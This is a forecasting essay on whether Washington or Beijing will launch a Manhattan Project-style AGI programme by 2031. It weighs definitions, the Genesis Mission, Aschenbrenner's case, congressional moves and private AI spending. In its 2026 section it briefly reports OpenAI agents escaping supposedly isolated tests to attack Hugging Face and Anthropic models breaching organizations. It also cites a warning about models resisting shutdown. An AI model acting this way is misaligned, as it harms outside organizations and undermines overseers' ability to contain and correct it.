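# Will the US or China launch a large government-run AGI project within five years, and how would rivals respond?

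## What would count as a government-run AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Private companies are doing most of the work to build it, and people in AI policy disagree about whether a government will take over the effort, as the United States took charge of building the atomic bomb. The forecasting question is whether the United States or China will launch a large state-led AGI programme by the end of 2031, and how private developers and the other government would respond.

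The answer depends heavily on how a forecaster defines a government-run project. In the strict sense, it is a single large programme in which a state decides when development starts and stops and obtains the resulting model for its own use. This definition excludes giving research grants, regulating a company's training, and buying a model that a company built on its own initiative.

Definitions of AGI also vary in how demanding they are. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper on how states might notice that AGI is close, Levin and Maas (2020) use the term for systems "at least at human level in every cognitive domain". Forecasters tend to want a narrower definition that a panel of judges could check.

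Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the US. Besides staff, their main input is compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2027 a national project could manage a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's if it pooled most of the country's AI chips. On the paper's figures, putting the existing chips under one organization would by itself give the largest project four to five times the compute it would otherwise have.

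### The Manhattan Project as a yardstick

The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project. The Army Corps of Engineers managed it, with a design laboratory at Los Alamos and fuel plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its peak year, it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4% of US GDP in 2025 was about $122 billion.

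Spending is a worse test of what counts as a government-run AGI project than it was in 2020. That year, Levin and Maas conceded that there was no clear threshold for a "Manhattan Project-level" effort and suggested, very roughly, ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which would put it out of reach of private companies. That was reasonable when no AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding. But Stargate, a private data-centre venture, now plans to spend up to $500 billion by 2029, or about $100 billion a year. Ten times that would be $1 trillion a year, more than 3% of American GDP, so a state project launched before 2032 probably won't stand out by its size.

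Two other features of the Manhattan Project apply more readily to an AGI project. It had one clear goal, and the government was the customer for what it produced. The Congressional Research Service cites both features to explain why later energy programmes did not resemble it.

### Two ways to settle the question

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote a forecasting question that the prediction-market site Manifold Markets has copied under the title *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*. A yes requires a large government investment in a single AI project, and Carlini would count any investment of $10 billion or more, "or equivalent". He would also count a government nationalizing an existing laboratory worth over $10 billion or forcing several smaller ones to merge. He would not count $10 billion that the National Science Foundation spread among academics to pursue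 whatever research they liked.

This test is looser than it looks. The project need not aim at AGI. Carlini's list of acceptable purposes includes AI safety and "other AI-related goals", so a $10 billion state programme for medical AI would qualify. The government has to fund the project but need not control it. Spending the Manhattan Project's share of GDP today would cost about $120 billion a year, 12 times the $10 billion required.

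The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used a test based on control in a 2025 forecasting workshop, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. It counted a system as the product of a government-led project only if the government both decided whether and when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model. Officials did not have to choose the training data or supervise the engineers if they had formal authority to start and stop development. A company could also keep a copy, as long as the government could deploy its own as it saw fit.

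IAPS also needed an end point, and chose a system it named AIR-10, which would make leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test this by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the candidate system, then having judges compare the results blind. The workshop asked how likely it is that, if AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, a government-led project will have built and acquired it. A more powerful system that the government builds later does not count, nor does a copy of AIR-10 that it obtains after a company has built it.

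The workshop divided government-led projects into five forms.

1. In a consortium, officials coordinate two or more laboratories in one centralized project, whoever owns them. A federal laboratory, a nationalized company and a private firm under contract could train one model together.
2. A single contractor agrees freely to build the system and does the work from beginning to end. The government might write a specification and invite bids, or design and finance the system jointly with one company.
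3. A government laboratory does the whole job. An agency must own most of the laboratory, or officials must make up most of its management or board. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory qualifies because the Department of Energy owns it, although a private partner runs it.
4. In nationalization midway, a private laboratory begins the project and a government laboratory completes it. The state might take the whole company, only the project team and its resources, or only the weights (the numbers that make up the model) of the system in training.
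5. Under legal compulsion, the state forces one private company to build the system. The likeliest instrument is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defence. A company that signed willingly, and only later had to put the government's order first, is still a contractor.

In the workshop's scheme, the category depends on when the government takes over. If Washington nationalized a company before the decisive project began, the project would count as a "government laboratory". If it did so during the project, that would count as "nationalization". If it waited until the model was finished, the takeover would not count at all. Carlini would count all three cases, as long as the company was worth enough.

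### The Genesis Mission, Stargate and a power to halt

The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest the US has come to a government-run AGI project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But it directs the Department of Energy only to build a platform of supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI agents and "domain-specific foundation models", and to apply it to problems such as fusion and critical materials, subject to congressional funding. It does not set a goal of AGI or give officials power over private companies' training runs. The mission's main stated goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

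By the autumn of 2026 the mission looked like a large research portfolio. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* counted 26 separate challenges, compared with the Manhattan Project's one goal, and found that most of the early money came from the Department of Energy's regular budget. In October the department added 12 larger awards and six smaller ones, for a first-year total of 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Despite that title, the 12 larger awards, which share $159 million according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, fund narrower work such as a digital model of a fusion device, the extraction of rare-earth elements and faster design of specialized chips.

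The funding is larger than those awards suggest, though still short of Carlini's threshold. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has committed another $2.5 billion in compute, model access and other help, FedScoop reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the department asked Congress for $1.2 billion to set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum that would oversee the mission. The House's spending bill gave that office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, and FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress had not reached a decision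 by late November, and stopgap funding was due to run out on 11 December. At $468 million a year, appropriations alone would take more than twenty years to reach $10 billion.

The Genesis Mission fails Carlini's test for now because the amount is too small and it doesn't appear to be a single project. It had $5 billion in commitments after one year, so the total might pass $10 billion well before 2031. A judge would then have to decide whether a shared platform plus several hundred awards is one project or a bundle of grants. On present evidence it is closer to a bundle. The mission fails the IAPS test more clearly. The department can start, stop and keep the scientific models it trains itself, but those are specialized tools. OpenAI and Anthropic still decide what happens to their own frontier models, even though both have signed memorandums with the department.

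Stargate is an easier case. It fails both tests, because the government neither puts up the money nor gets the models. OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, each own 40% of the venture, and their partners are the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Trump did announce it at the White House on 21 January 2025 and offer emergency declarations to speed up its energy supply. Some newspapers compared it with the Manhattan Project, and its scale justifies the comparison.

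A law that only lets officials halt a training run would not count, because the government acquires nothing. IAPS considered a nearly identical case, in which the White House receives daily reports on a company's run and can force it to stop, but the president never intervenes and the company deploys its model unhindered. A law that only requires companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model would not count either, because officials have no say over the training. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a combination of the two laws could qualify, even if Congress founded no laboratory and bought no chips. In that case, the answer to Carlini's question would most likely still be no.

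| Case | Carlini's question | The IAPS conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, late 2026 | No, though the sum is growing | No |
| Stargate | No | No |
| A law that lets officials halt a run | No | No |
| The same law plus a duty to hand over a copy | Probably no | Possibly yes |
| Nationalizing a $10 billion developer after its model is finished | Yes | No |
| A single $10 billion state programme for medical AI | Yes | No |
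| A $3 billion contract for a model that officials can start, stop and keep | No | Yes, if it is the first AIR-10 |

Each test counts some cases that the other excludes, so no fixed adjustment can convert a forecast on one into a forecast on the other. Someone who expects the US government to spend heavily on AI but leave frontier development to private companies should assign a high probability to Carlini's question and a low one to the workshop's. Someone who expects officials to quietly take legal control of a leading company should do the reverse. A Chinese project can also settle Carlini's question, whereas the workshop excluded every scenario in which AIR-10 first appears outside the United States.

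### Launching, finishing and finishing first

Carlini's question is only about whether a project launches, so a government could commit $10 billion, waste all of it, and still produce a yes. The Strategic Computing Initiative is a loose precedent. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of what people would now call AGI. Levin and Maas think DARPA misjudged how ready the science was, and they expect that states may make the same mistake again, perhaps several times before one of them judges it correctly.

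A government could launch an AGI project before the end of 2031 and finish it afterwards. Franklin Roosevelt gave the bomb programme secret, tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, and the Army tested a bomb in July 1945. An AGI project that began in 2029 and followed the same schedule might still be running at the end of 2031. Secrecy can also make it hard to tell when a project started. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 for a project they knew almost nothing about. A comparable AI programme could exist in 2031 without enough public evidence to confirm it, although Levin and Maas argue that AI research is open enough for rumours to spread.

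The workshop's 34% is the probability that a government project finishes first, given that AIR-10 arrives first in the United States by 2035. If that condition had a one-half chance of being met, the unconditional probability would be 17%. That would still differ from the probability of a launch by the end of 2031. It includes projects that begin between 2032 and 2035, which raises it, and excludes projects that fail or lose to a private company, which lowers it.

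## The case that Washington will launch one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting a government-run project in essays published in June 2024. He presents the project mainly as a prediction. He writes that he would almost never advocate heavy government involvement in technology, but he expects the United States to have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, whatever people in Silicon Valley prefer. His reasoning has four premises.

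1. AI will reach human level around 2027 if recent trends hold. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, calls this "strikingly plausible". In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, he argues, OpenAI's models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a bright high-school student. Training compute was growing about threefold a year and the efficiency of algorithms by about as much again, according to the chapter summary in BMann Consulting's *Article*. Multiplied together, those rates give about a tenfold gain every year.
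2. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will decide military competition. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as his example. An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. If AI systems did the research, he thinks, a century of military progress could take less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. It might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.
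3. China can compete by building faster and stealing. Over the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has, and Aschenbrenner judged its domestically made chips good enough for the job. He expected American developers to keep better algorithms, but only if they could keep them secret. In 2024 he gave them 12 to 24 months before they leaked the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party, a warning that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) picked out.
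4. A start-up cannot protect such a system. Stopping a determined intelligence service would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure government facilities and physical protection for data centres. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he argues that security alone is enough to require a government project. He adds that no country would let a chief executive command its most powerful weapon, and that competing companies would not slow down when safety required it.

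An official who believed all four would be unlikely to leave the work to a company. Aschenbrenner expects officials to be persuaded late and suddenly, as they were about Covid in March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring the virus to appropriating more than 10% of GDP. He thought the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure or helping a novice make a bioweapon. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories might also cause this change.

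The 2027 date for AGI is the easiest part of the case to criticize. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argues that Aschenbrenner based it on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But even if AGI arrives later, Washington could still launch a project by the forecasting question's deadline, the end of 2031, because officials would only have to believe that AGI was near.

### What he thinks it would look like

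Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not a military takeover of OpenAI. The big cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government might form a joint venture, and the laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay for chips and power, which he estimates would cost trillions of dollars, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the senior officials. Britain, Japan and South Korea might join under a pact like the one Roosevelt and Churchill made to pool their atomic research. Companies could sell civilian applications once the dangerous period had passed.

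Such a joint venture could count as a government-run project in the strict sense, but Aschenbrenner's prediction is looser. He says the effort will be a defence project "whether nominally private or not", so he could fairly claim to be right even if companies kept every important decision and merely worked under military-grade security. In that case, the answer to the forecasting question would be no.

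### From a recommendation to a committee

Five months after the essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) took the idea to Congress, which had created the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* listed an AGI programme first among its ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners approved the report. It asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a stricter definition than most forecasters use.

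They proposed giving the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, so that it could sign long agreements with AI, cloud and data-centre companies without depending on each year's budget. They also proposed a "DX" rating for goods that AI developers need. DX is the top priority rating in the Pentagon's system for applying the Defense Production Act, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others that conflict with them. A chipmaker would therefore have to serve the project ahead of its commercial customers.

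The recommendation contains no budget and leaves open who would decide when a training run starts or stops. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to contract with AI companies to do the work, and he said the Apollo and Manhattan projects had also relied on contracts with companies. He added that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

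The commission's evidence about China was weak for such a bold proposal. The commissioners judged the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That judgement covers emerging technologies in general, so it provides little evidence about AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for a race "threadbare". Kuiken explained the proposal as a precaution. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This is a reasonable argument for watching China closely but weak grounds for a crash programme, because the same assumption would justify one in almost any field.

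Two years later, Congress has created a committee but not the programme. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. A version became law that December in the annual defence policy act, under the broader name of Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Senior defence officials must meet quarterly, study where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The same act addresses Aschenbrenner's worry about theft by telling the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign states, as Lawfare describes. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up the military's adoption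 of AI.

According to Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies are contributing to the Genesis Mission. Money has therefore flowed from companies to the government, the reverse of what the commission had in mind.

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, who promoted the AGI plan together in 2025, now lead the commission, as its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* page shows. In August 2026, Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation while discussing its work on Chinese data policy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. The November report makes 30 recommendations and focuses on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

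Aschenbrenner's answer to all this is that the atomic bomb also began with a committee. Officials formed the Advisory Committee on Uranium after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full effort began only in December 1941. The same interval, a little over two years, would run from the creation of the Pentagon's new committee to the first half of 2028. The parallel is selective, since most committees don't lead to a Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. This analogy also makes the prediction hard to test before 2028, because Washington could be inactive until then whether or not it later launches a project.

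### Three alarms in 2026

The demonstration Aschenbrenner expected has arguably happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

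Congress responded with oversight. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction, and that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill to expand the reporting of safety incidents. These steps all rest on the assumption that companies will go on building the systems. But the incident may have been too mild to test the theory, since the breach hit Hugging Face rather than critical infrastructure such as a power grid, and no one died.

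OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra more closely fit the idea of a company holding a weapon. *Path to Astra* (2026) described the model as OpenAI's first to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it, but limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On Aschenbrenner's reasoning, officials should have wanted to make that choice themselves, but OpenAI kept the model and set the limits. Washington moved only weakly toward oversight. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a commitment on frontier AI at the White House, but it was voluntary and non-binding, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out.

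AI developers then asked for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI models. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that competing laboratories could not slow down without coordination. Aschenbrenner also thought that ordinary regulation would be too slow for the final stage and that government officials would have to take command.

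So far the people who agree with Amodei have proposed rules and inquiries. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes embedded independent reviewers and a bipartisan commission, and describes Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes a joint committee of the House and Senate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes). That limit is half of what GPT-4 took in 2023. Both bills are still in committee.

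The Trump administration prefers voluntary pledges and continued American development, while the Democrats who won both chambers in November are promising subpoenas and investigations. They disagree about how much to restrain the companies, but neither is proposing that the government do the research. Aschenbrenner was roughly right about when the mood would change, but so far the change has led to demands to supervise or stop AI developers.

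### Inviting a takeover

Another argument for expecting a takeover does not depend on China. In March 2026, at a summit held by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, said technology companies can't announce that they will take everyone's white-collar job, refuse to help the armed forces, and then expect to escape nationalization. Futurism reports that Elon Musk replied "Good point". The journalist Kevin Roose feared that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon at the time was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. Sam Altman of OpenAI, however, thought a government AGI project unlikely on the current course.

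David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, similarly warned in June that companies that describe their product as a weapon that ends jobs are inviting the state to take it. The next day Trump told reporters that he liked the idea of a "partnership" with AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, connected the remark to Sanders's support for partial public ownership. A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits but would not by itself let officials decide when training starts or stops.

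Karp and Sacks have an interest in persuading AI companies to be friendlier to the military or the administration, so their warnings are partly a form of pressure, but the mechanism is still plausible. Companies would also find the advice hard to follow, because firms that sell shares have to disclose their risks. Anthropic warns in its draft prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown, according to a Reuters report that Common Dreams cites.

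The weak point in this argument is that an angry public might not want the government to build AGI. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in November. Voters also decided about 45 local ballot measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A politician who seized a laboratory to protect jobs would have little reason to finish building the system that threatens those jobs. The seizure might still resolve Carlini's question as a yes, but it would meet the IAPS test only if the government then completed the decisive system.

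### Whether a rival is close

Aschenbrenner's case depends most on the belief that China is close. Without it, a government could address theft with security rules, and reckless executives by licensing them or making them wait. Fear of losing a race would justify the great expense and disruption of pooling the country's chips and researchers.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In November, Republican chairmen in the House published an investigation of Chinese AI models through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China. They found that Chinese models performed near the frontier, but that much of this apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. Developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, then trained their own models on them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban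 on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

This supports Aschenbrenner's concern about stealing, but he most feared the theft of a model's weights. If the stolen system could do AI research, the thief might use it to pull ahead. Copying a model's answers tends to leave the copier behind, because the other side has to build the model first. The chairmen's remedies also point away from a secret project. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and to build competitive American open-weight models, which anyone can download.

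Compute is a clearer obstacle for China. Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to make enough chips for the largest training runs within a few years. But according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the USCC's 2026 report describes a significant gap in computing power, mainly because of American export controls, and Huawei and Cambricon are still behind Nvidia.

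Washington has not behaved as though a few months' lead would decide the balance of power. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Congress looks more worried than the administration. In late October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. This resembled the kind of discovery that Aschenbrenner thought would set off a government project, although it did not involve a spy inside an AI laboratory. According to Lau and colleagues, it was followed by plans for investigations and a push by both parties to write tighter chip controls into the annual defence bill. Export controls are an alternative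 to a Manhattan Project because they aim to preserve the American lead by slowing China down, and each year they appear to work weakens the case for a crash programme.

Several developments would show that the premise is true. A Chinese company could match the best American model on new tests, with good evidence that it had not trained on the outputs of American models. China could start running a cluster of domestic chips large enough for a frontier training run. Investigators could establish that Chinese agents had stolen a leading model's weights, a theft that would immediately erase the American lead. Another popular and cheap Chinese chatbot would be much weaker evidence, because a company can build one while staying slightly behind the leading American companies.

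Whether Washington launches a project depends more on what it believes about China's effort than on the effort's actual size, which could turn out to be small. The Pentagon's steering committee has to assess adversaries' progress in its report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027. A finding that China was within months of the American frontier, and had the chips to stay there, would make Aschenbrenner's prediction more likely to come true than any of the alarms of 2026.

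## The case that private companies will keep the lead

Even an official who thought China was only months behind might leave AGI to private companies, because they seem likely to build it sooner than a government could. They have far more money than Congress is likely to give a government project, and they already employ most of the leading researchers. A government project would have one advantage over them, the power to pool everyone's chips, which no company has.

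### The money

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026. In January they had planned about $640 billion. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

If Congress gave an AGI project 0.3% of GDP every year, a little less than the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, the project would get $92 billion a year, based on the GDP figure of about $30.5 trillion behind Berg and Ho's calculations. The four companies are investing about eight times as much, or roughly $2 billion a day. Actual federal budgets for AI research are far smaller than $92 billion. The Senate's draft would give the Genesis Mission $468 million for a year, which the companies spend in less than six hours. Federal agencies have committed $5 billion to the mission, which the companies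 spend in two and a half days.

These comparisons overstate the private side's advantage, because they combine four separate companies and much of what those companies build has little to do with AGI. Epoch AI, the research group that published Berg and Ho's estimate, concludes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. OpenAI, probably the largest user among the five, planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A state project with $92 billion a year would spend nearly twice as much.

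A state could afford to compete with any single developer, but the difficulty is political. Congress would have to approve almost 200 times the amount in the Senate's Genesis draft for something shareholders are already paying for.

Shareholders may not keep paying at this rate. The four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day in late October after they reported their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon had all spent more cash than they took in. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America nonetheless estimates the big cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate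 limit on frontier developers, but that was before the sell-off. If private funding dried up, federal money would matter much more, and a developer short of cash might welcome it.

### Researchers and procurement

A government would also struggle to hire the right people. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, criticizes the assumption that a government can attract and keep leading AI experts simply by paying more. There are few such experts. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, writes in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Some of these researchers might refuse to join a race. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier",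 according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (Townhall, 2026).

This is a good argument against a government laboratory but a weaker one against other kinds of project. Under a contract or in a consortium, researchers could keep their employer, pay and colleagues while officials decided when training started and stopped. The strict vetting and move to a secure site that Aschenbrenner expects would probably cause more resignations than government control itself.

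Companies build faster than the federal government procures. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Congress, by contrast, was already almost two months late in settling the Genesis Mission's budget.

Governments can buy much faster in an emergency. Federal officials invoked the Defense Production Act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, Berg and Ho note, and the Manhattan Project used a similar power, a priority rating called AAA, to get its orders filled first. Slow procurement is therefore a reason to doubt that a project would succeed if it were launched in ordinary times, but less of one if it begins in an emergency, as Aschenbrenner expects.

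### A product like electricity

Aschenbrenner's premises also seem to imply that governments would have run large projects for earlier technologies, which didn't happen. Electricity spread quickly, gave countries that had it a large advantage over those without it, and became essential to making every tank and missile, but no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Private companies did most of the early work and still produce most of the supply. Steel and computing have similar histories.

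Armed forces usually protect only the last few steps of production. An air force keeps a stealth bomber's blueprints and its engineers' knowledge secret, but the factory can run on ordinary electricity and buy many parts on the open market. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of the supply chain and are the only customers. The US government also started the atomic project itself, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out. A government AGI project, by contrast, would have to displace companies already doing the work.

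Demand for AI looks much more like demand for electricity than for a bomb, because the public uses it widely. OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and a government that took over the company would have to keep serving them or cut them off. The government could instead buy a general model and add its own secret data and tools. OpenAI made a similar separation between public and non-public use when it restricted the public version of GPT-6 Astra.

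The comparison with electricity fails partly because a model, unlike an electricity industry, can be stolen by copying a file. A spy who copied the weights would need only chips to run the finished model. Frontier training also depends on enormous clusters of chips, which governments can find and control much as they control uranium enrichment.

The comparison with electricity becomes weaker as it takes less work to turn a trained general model into a militarily useful system. In 2024 that still seemed to take a lot of work, because models needed a lot of extra software to finish long tasks. A government could have kept that software secret while leaving the models in private hands. The Hugging Face attack, which agents carried out by themselves, suggests that less work is needed now.

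### An administration that prefers companies

The economist Tyler Cowen argues against nationalization on the grounds that the strongest models, even in China, exist because private companies built them, according to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026). In *The AI arms race* (2026), an extract he published on Marginal Revolution, he suggests combining capitalism with careful military procurement, which would make the government a customer. Private companies do have this track record, but it can't be compared with a government's because, as far as anyone outside government knows, no state has put similar resources into a frontier model of its own.

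Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, makes a fuller free-market argument in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a way to discover what works, because companies try many approaches and most fail. He thinks a government that owned even part of AI developers would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue, so the country would try fewer approaches. He also expects officials to use ownership for other purposes. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and Thierer fears similar pressure over what AI models tell their users. He would address AI's risks through broad taxes and general regulation.

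Most of this is about what Washington should do, so it is only indirect evidence of what Washington will do. Some of Thierer's examples suggest that the administration has no firm objection to state ownership. In the year before he wrote, it obtained equity stakes or "golden shares" in a dozen companies, including Intel. Senior officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. But David Sacks has warned that nationalizing AI would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

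The administration's record is consistent with a preference for influencing companies over running research, and some of its sympathizers share that preference. The Townhall column calls for a second White House accord, under which developers would spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving customers and researchers, partly because this would need no new agency. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost three years before the forecasting deadline, so he will be in office for less than half of the remaining time.

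### Operation Warp Speed as the alternative

Laye models his alternative to a Manhattan Project on Operation Warp Speed, the partnership between the US government and private companies that produced RNA vaccines against Covid in a year. For AI, the government would define the goal, which Laye suggests should be AIR-10, the threshold from the IAPS workshop, and the tests for reaching it. Officials would then coordinate compute and infrastructure, protect the work from foreign spies, arrange partnerships with allies and manage what the developers disclosed. They would also pay for a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups. Laye is certain that the right coordination would produce AIR-10 within a year, but he offers no estimate to support this.

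He also overstates the workshop's findings when he says it confirmed that a second Manhattan Project was "not feasible". The participants, six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts, thought a private developer was more likely to build AIR-10 first, but they still gave a government-led project a 34% chance.

A Warp Speed programme might count as a yes on Carlini's question if the government put $10 billion into it and a judge accepted it as a single project. But it would fail the IAPS test unless officials could also stop the training and take the finished model.

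### Two years ahead of schedule

The best quantitative argument for a state project is Berg and Ho's July 2025 estimate. They asked how large a training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private chips and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo projects did at their peaks. They assumed ample political support and focused on physical limits. Their calculation has four main inputs.

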